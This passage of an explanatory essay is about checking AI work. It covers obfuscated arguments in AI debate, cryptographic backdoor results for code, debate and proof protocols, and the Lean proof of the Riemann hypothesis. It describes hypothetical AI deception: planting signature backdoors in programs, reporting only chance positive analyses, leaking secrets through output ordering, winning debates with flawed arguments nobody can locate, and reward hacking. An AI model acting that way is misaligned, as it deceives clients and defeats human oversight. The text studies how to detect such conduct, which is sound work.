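This evidence is suggestive, but Barnes and Christiano don't report how often judges chose the wrong answer. In reply to a reader, Barnes said they hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found flaws the debaters missed. It was also less clear how much the tactic helped in debates without a fixed structure, because a dishonest debater could already use ambiguity or change the subject.

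An obfuscated argument differs from a backdoor or a booby trap in that its author doesn't know where the flaw is, so a whistleblower would have no key or witness to produce. There is also no theorem that the flaw is hard to find. The expert does know that the conclusion is false, but can't prove it to the judge by pointing to a bad step.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is short enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives one reason arguments get so long. Reasoning that is short in a form an AI can judge may be far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. Later debate protocols and formal proofs are meant to reduce this problem.

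### What a transfer of the theorems would need

To apply the theorems about derivatives and backdoors to an AI's work, someone would have to supply four things:

- a defined distribution of honest outputs, because tampering is undetectable only by comparison with what an honest producer would have delivered
- a producer with a secret and a reason to use it
- a hard planted problem that fits the form of the output
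- a checker who can only inspect the finished output.

Code comes closest to meeting the mathematical requirements. For the signature backdoor, the honest reference is the program before the signature check is added, so nobody has to describe what honest programs look like in general. As with language models, any program whose inputs have room for a signature could contain a branch that only a key holder can activate, and a client couldn't rule this out by testing. The 2024 argument about obfuscated networks also applies to obfuscated programs, since obfuscation works on programs in the first place.

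Neither argument applies to code that the client can read and understand. A signature check is easy to spot in a short program, but a large system may contain many legitimate ones. A client can also refuse obfuscated code.

A signature backdoor in code is useful only to someone who has the key. An AI that inserted one on its own would have to pass the key to someone or store it for later use. A person who controls the AI could supply the key and would have a more obvious reason to want the backdoor than the AI would.

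Besides inspecting the code, the client can run it in a restricted environment, or ask another developer to rewrite it from the specification without seeing the original. A rewrite would remove a hidden branch even if nobody had found it, just as randomly reassigning loans breaks up a booby trap. But it might cost as much as the original work.

Research reports rarely have a well-defined honest distribution, because honest researchers choose different data and methods, and nobody can say how often a particular combination should occur. The producer's secret is easier to imagine. Suppose an AI runs 40 analyses on pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. It should get about two positive results. It could report only those and keep the other analyses secret, and it would have a reason to do so if its training rewarded positive findings.

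This AI resembles the bank, which knows which loans are bad before it builds the pools. But no amount of computing would let the report's reader recover the 38 missing analyses. The situation is therefore closer to the ordinary lemons problem than to the computational one, and a complete log of the analyses would solve it. A planted flaw that is computationally hard to find would be more plausible if the report came with something much larger, such as a dataset or a trained model. Checkers can also repeat an experiment or collect new data, although this may be impractical for a study that took five years.

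Advice more clearly fails to meet the mathematical requirements. If a company asks whether to merge with a rival, there is no known probability distribution of honest recommendations to compare the answer with. The answer may also contain only about 50 claims, whereas the theorems about planted structures concern very large random objects. A reader could go through every claim, even if some were hard to judge.

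The requirements about the producer and the checker fit advice better. Barnes and Christiano worry about a model that recommends a plan because of consequences that it predicts and its users wouldn't like. A company can't test a merger and then undo it, so it may have to inspect the advice instead. AI checkers may help less with advice than with code, given METR's results on tasks that need judgement. The obfuscated arguments problem is therefore a better guide for advice than the theorems are.

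### No general inspector, but many checkable outputs

In the theorems, "undetectable" describes a way of producing outputs, not a single output. For any particular program, either an inspector that always answers "tampered" or one that always answers "honest" will be right, and the difficulty is knowing which to use. But if a producer uses one of the constructions, every efficient inspector does little better than guess whether an output came from that producer or an honest one. This is much stronger than saying that every inspector makes occasional mistakes, but it applies only when someone has used the construction.

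People may therefore be able to check a particular output even if no method can check every output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Yet anyone can see that a program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 and then exits will stop. Similarly, a buyer who can't certify an arbitrary portfolio can still confirm that a seller has followed Zuckerman's prescribed layout.

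The amount of work behind an output is also a poor guide to how hard the output is to check. Factoring the 270-digit number took an enormous amount of computation, but one multiplication confirms the answer.

Clients can take advantage of this by accepting only outputs in a form they can check. They would then have to reject some good work, and a difficult decision may have no such form. An output may also be impossible to check for reasons unrelated to these theorems, such as missing data or a lack of time.

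### The dispute over relevance

Some researchers think these theorems show that inspection will become unreliable as AI outputs get longer. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient, general-purpose filter on a language model's prompts or outputs can catch everything harmful. They grant that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived flaws in cryptography have repeatedly foreshadowed real attacks. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a weakness that had once seemed theoretical.

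METR's figures give this position some support. If the length of AI work keeps growing tenfold a year and people spend the same time on reviews, the share they can check will fall by a factor of ten each year. AI systems have also become good at cryptography, as the attack on HAWK and the lattice results of November 2026 show. To hide something, a model could use a published construction instead of having to discover one by accident.

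The opposing view is that worst-case constructions are weak evidence about what trained models produce. In every theorem about backdoors, someone deliberately chooses a key and builds the model around it, and no one has shown that ordinary training does anything similar by itself. Kaneko's experiments suggest that it doesn't, because fine-tuning installed only rules that a defender with labelled examples could also learn.

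Theoretical weaknesses don't always lead to practical ones. For example, the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't help with any input that a computer could store. Ball and colleagues themselves note that filtering outputs is trivial when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful.

A client who can only inspect the work has no general guarantee of detecting deception by a capable producer, and faster computers won't change that if the hardness assumptions hold. But the theorems don't imply that any particular piece of AI work is likely to contain a hidden fault. That depends on whether models have the motive and opportunity to plant one, which can't be determined by mathematics. Kaneko's results don't answer this either, because they concern rules that a model learns from examples, and a model could deliberately write a signature check into a program without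 learning to do so from examples.

Obfuscated arguments seem a more likely problem in ordinary use, because making them requires no cryptography or secret information. It might not even require an intention to deceive. Barnes and Christiano argue that when nobody knows the right answer, training is likely to reward whatever sounds plausible to human supervisors, and a long argument with a flaw that nobody can locate may sound very plausible. Barnes also raised the possibility that models could use such arguments even if people aren't naturally good at making them, in which case tests with human debaters would understate the problem.

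## Requiring outputs that come with a proof, 2018 to 2026

One way to make outputs easy to check is to demand a proof with each one, as buyers could under Zuckerman's proposal for derivatives. By the early 1990s, theorists had shown how much this can achieve for mathematical claims. Since 2018, researchers have tried to extend it to claims that depend on human judgement.

### Checking a computation by reading a few places

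In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim by answering questions, some of them random. The proof is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound if no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false one except with small probability. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, recounts Shamir's 1992 proof that a polynomial-time verifier can check in this way anything that a computer could work out with a polynomial amount of memory.

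Shamir's theorem covers the claim that a graph has no clique of a given size, a claim with no obvious short written proof. But the prover may need an astronomical amount of computation, so the theorem doesn't give an honest seller a practical way to prove that a portfolio has no booby trap.

A probabilistically checkable proof needs no conversation. The prover writes the evidence in a special encoding, and the verifier reads a few random places in it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe the main result, the PCP theorem. If a computer can check solutions to a problem in polynomial time, then a prover can encode a solution so that reading just three random bits is a meaningful test of it. A wrong solution may pass one such test, so the verifier repeats it. (Sanjeev Arora, who helped prove this theorem, was later one of the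 authors of the derivatives result.)

An example shows why the encoding matters. Suppose an AI produces a list of 10,000 numbers, in which each should be the square of the one before, plus 1, modulo a prime of about a billion. A random sample of 300 steps would usually miss a single mistake. The prover can instead find a polynomial f, of degree below 10,000, whose values f(1), f(2), …, f(10,000) are the numbers in the list. If every step is right, f(x + 1) − f(x)² − 1 is zero at x = 1, 2, …, 9,999, so it is a multiple of Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 9,999). The prover also supplies the polynomial q that satisfies

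f(x + 1) − f(x)² − 1 = Z(x)q(x).

If any step is wrong, no such q exists. The two sides are then different polynomials of degree below 20,000, so they agree at fewer than 20,000 of the billion possible values of x. A verifier who picks x at random and looks up f(x), f(x + 1) and q(x) finds the mistake more than 99.99% of the time.

The verifier also has to confirm that the tables of values come from polynomials of low degree, which takes more random readings. The prover must fix the tables before seeing x, for example by publishing a cryptographic hash of them. The result is an "argument", which is sound only against provers who lack the computing power to break the hash. Here a hardness assumption protects the verifier, whereas in the backdoor theorems it protects the person who tampers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that systems of this kind are already in wide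 use.

### Steps that depend on human judgement

The encoding works because every step obeys a known equation, but a step such as "a careful lawyer would accept this clause" does not obey one. Theorists model such a step as a query to an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem and the PCP theorem are both false for computations that can consult an arbitrary oracle. If the computation's result depends on every one of the oracle's answers being right, the verifier has to check them all, which is the intuition Chen and colleagues give for a later impossibility proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan.

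Classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out each check exactly, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers people who make mistakes while reviewing an AI's answer.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between two AIs as a way around the oracle problem. Training rewards whichever AI convinces the human judge. They proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can decide every question that Shamir's verifier could. Unlike Shamir's theorem, their result still holds when the computation consults an oracle.

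One of the protocols in the 2023 paper shows why a second debater helps. Suppose the two disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps. The first debater states what the computer's memory contained halfway through, and the second says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this process on that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks that step, which may require human judgement.

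In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "doubly-efficient" debates, in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one version, the first debater writes out the whole computation and the second points to a single step. The judge examines only that step, so the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

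Because people disagree, another version treats each judgement as a probability. In the paper's example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the second AI objects, human raters examine the study, and the first AI wins if close to three quarters of them find such a flaw.

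The number of raters needed grows as K², where K is the largest factor by which small changes in the judgements can change the probability of the final answer. It does not grow with the length of the work. With the paper's constants and K = 1, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million human judgements, because the judge tests whether the raters' share is within 1/600 of the prediction. Even with a tighter analysis, measuring a share that precisely would take hundreds of thousands of judgements.

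A bigger limitation is that the first debater has to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

### Estimating where the flaw is

Debaters can avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into parts and examining only one of them. But this lets a dishonest debater win with an obfuscated argument, in which nobody can locate the false part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the second debater's task from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each part is to be true. In simplified form, the debate between the prover, Alice, and the estimator, Bob, goes as follows:

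1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes". Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
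4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities selects one combination, and a fixed rule determines whether the original claim would then be true (1) or false (0). Alice wins the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if she called its direction correctly, and loses it if she didn't.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they return to step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

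Bob loses whatever Alice wins, and the stakes rise each round.

Suppose Alice bases a false claim on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing, even though Bob never finds the flaw. If all ten were true and Alice knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time.

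A dishonest Bob can exploit how small that gain is. When all ten subclaims are true, he can call the main claim almost certainly false while being only ten percentage points wrong about each subclaim. Over several rounds, Alice's reward for honesty could become tiny.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be right, ρ is 10, because it's possible that exactly one subclaim, chosen at random, is wrong each time. Each subclaim is then wrong only a tenth of the time, but the conclusion is always wrong.

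An argument from many studies can be much more stable. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. Overturning the majority means reversing at least 17 of the 66, or about 26% of them, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, reversing any one of them overturns the majority, and ρ is 50.

The main theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) if she has a ρ-stable argument whose parts she can answer, where d is the number of levels of splitting. For any strategy, stable or not, some Bob can limit Alice's average payoff to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η. Alice may therefore lose with a correct argument if it is unstable, but a dishonest Alice can't use instability to win.

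Bob needs on the order of q × 2^(3q) × nd²/η² times as much computation as Alice, where n is the length of the input. The factor 2^(3q) is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99 studies. The theorem treats q as a small constant, so it gives no practical guarantee for a debate that considers all 99 studies at once. The proof also constructs Bob using the correct answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training must still find one.

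The theorem originally relied on a definition of stability that used the wrong kind of probability. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition.

### Newer protocols and tests

In prover-estimator debate, honesty is rewarded only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both weaknesses with a simpler protocol. Alice splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can then either win by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a subclaim to examine further.

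If Alice is lying when she says that two thirds of the studies support her, she must have falsely labelled at least a sixth of all the studies as supportive. If Bob picks one of the studies she labelled supportive at random, he catches a lie at least a quarter of the time. An argument with three levels, in which each claim splits into 99 subclaims, has 970,299 parts at the bottom. If every level has this degree of stability, Bob exposes a lie in each debate with probability at least 1/64, and about 190 debates give him a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

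Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d judgements, so their protocol is nearly optimal. No such protocol saves the judge any work on arguments in which every step is essential, because ρ then equals the number of subclaims. For a long chain of essential steps, the judge can either read everything or use knowledge about how the steps work.

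Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable AIs with suitable incentives, at least one of which tells the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. They designed single-prover proofs for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. The verifier needs on the order of 1/ε human judgements. However, someone has to specify the whole computation in advance, whereas a debater can decide how to split a claim during the debate.

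Tests of simpler kinds of debate with language models have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit in subjects with checkable answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that only human judges benefited. It also mentions the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the intended task. Stopping debaters from exploiting the judge's weaknesses is still an open problem.

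### Models that prove their own answers

For tasks with a formal definition, a model can learn to supply a proof with each answer. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum call such models "self-proving models" in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). For instance, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 could answer 6 and add that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The equation implies that any number dividing both 84 and 30 also divides 6, so the verifier only has to check the equation and confirm that 6 divides both numbers.

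Chen and colleagues explain that the model needs to succeed only on most inputs from some distribution, but the verifier must reject wrong answers from any prover. A backdoor could therefore make the model fail, but it would have only a small chance of getting the verifier to accept a wrong answer. The client doesn't need to know how the model was trained. However, people have to design the verifier by hand for each task, according to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024).

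### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. Lean's kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from fixed rules. Random sampling is unnecessary because a computer can feasibly check every step.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They followed four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. The formal statement has to match what mathematicians mean, the code has to compile, the code has to prove that exact statement, and the proof has to be valid.

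People had to judge the first of these by reading. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, a function closely tied to the prime numbers, has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In Lean this takes two lines, which Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Lean statement also excludes the point 1, where the usual zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the definition assigns an arbitrary one there.

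Those two lines depend on the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described their work on the definition and the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, well before Alpöge's proof. Experts had checked both, and Alpöge had no opportunity to make the statement easier.

Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is identical to Mathlib's statement. Sutherland found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. This needed checking because anyone writing Lean can declare a new axiom, even the theorem itself, and the kernel will accept it. One independent checker took 28 minutes to check the whole proof on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64.

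The chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. The communities therefore ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code. They used several checkers because kernels can have bugs that let false proofs through, and AI had found some in Lean's kernel earlier in 2026. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

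So people could be confident in the theorem before anyone had explained the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page guide written with three AI systems. The version of 22 November still relies on 13 unproved hypotheses and takes other steps directly from the Lean code. A shorter Lean proof, of about 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November and may make the argument easier to follow.

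### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot determine whether a formal statement means what its reader thinks it means. Xena gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Nobody could prove it, and the failure would reveal the mistake.

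A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. If the Riemann hypothesis were stated using a definition of the zeta function with no zeros, "every zero has real part 1/2" would be trivially true. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built small files that misuse definitions in this way, including some that seem to prove 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven test files passed every automatic check, and only a person reading the definitions could see the trick.

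Reading them is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain everything the proof claims and that the other 175,185 only support it. But newer areas of mathematics may lack trusted definitions. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. This makes a false statement unlikely, but the statement could still be weaker than intended.

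A reader may also assume that Lean code proves more than it does. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the mathematics papers it published in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

### A program that AI wrote and proved correct

People can state and prove properties of software in the same way, as they did for con-leche, one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is sound. Con-leche runs 31% fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

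The theorem covers con-leche's source code, so a bug in the compiler that turns it into a working program could still cause errors. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions to go unnoticed.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche will accept any particular valid proof, so a program that rejected everything would also satisfy it. When Sutherland first tried the versions of con-leche and its Rust translation that came with Lean, neither could check the Riemann proof because they didn't support one of its constructions. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

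### Specifications that leave something out

If a specification defines the correct output for every input, proving that a program meets the specification rules out any backdoor that would change the output, including the signature backdoors that testing can't find.

Few specifications are that complete. Suppose a client asks for a program that sorts customer records by surname, and the AI proves that the output contains the same records in alphabetical order. Twenty customers called Smith can appear in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ correct orders. A dishonest producer could leak about 61 bits of secret information through the choice of order, and the proof would still be valid. The client could prevent this by requiring a fixed order for ties, but would have to anticipate the problem. The specification may also omit limits on how long the program takes or what it writes to its logs, and sorting by surname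 may not be what the client needed.

In empirical research, a proof can show that a reported figure follows from a data file by a stated formula, but not that someone measured the data accurately. Li and colleagues note that clients also expect things they don't think to write down, such as that the AI won't pick out only its most surprising results. Debate could help if the conclusion rests on enough separate evidence to be stable. But the judge has to be right about the individual pieces, and the 2023 paper left open whether debate still works when human judgement is wrong about some questions.

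Advice is harder still. If a recommendation depends on 50 essential claims and a judge has a 98% chance of being right about each, the chance of being right about all 50 is only about 36%, assuming the errors are independent. Splitting the advice up may still help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest. For a proposed merger, an AI could prove that the combined company could repay its debts under a stated sales forecast and then defend the forecast in a debate, but it couldn't prove whether the owners would be happy with the resulting company.
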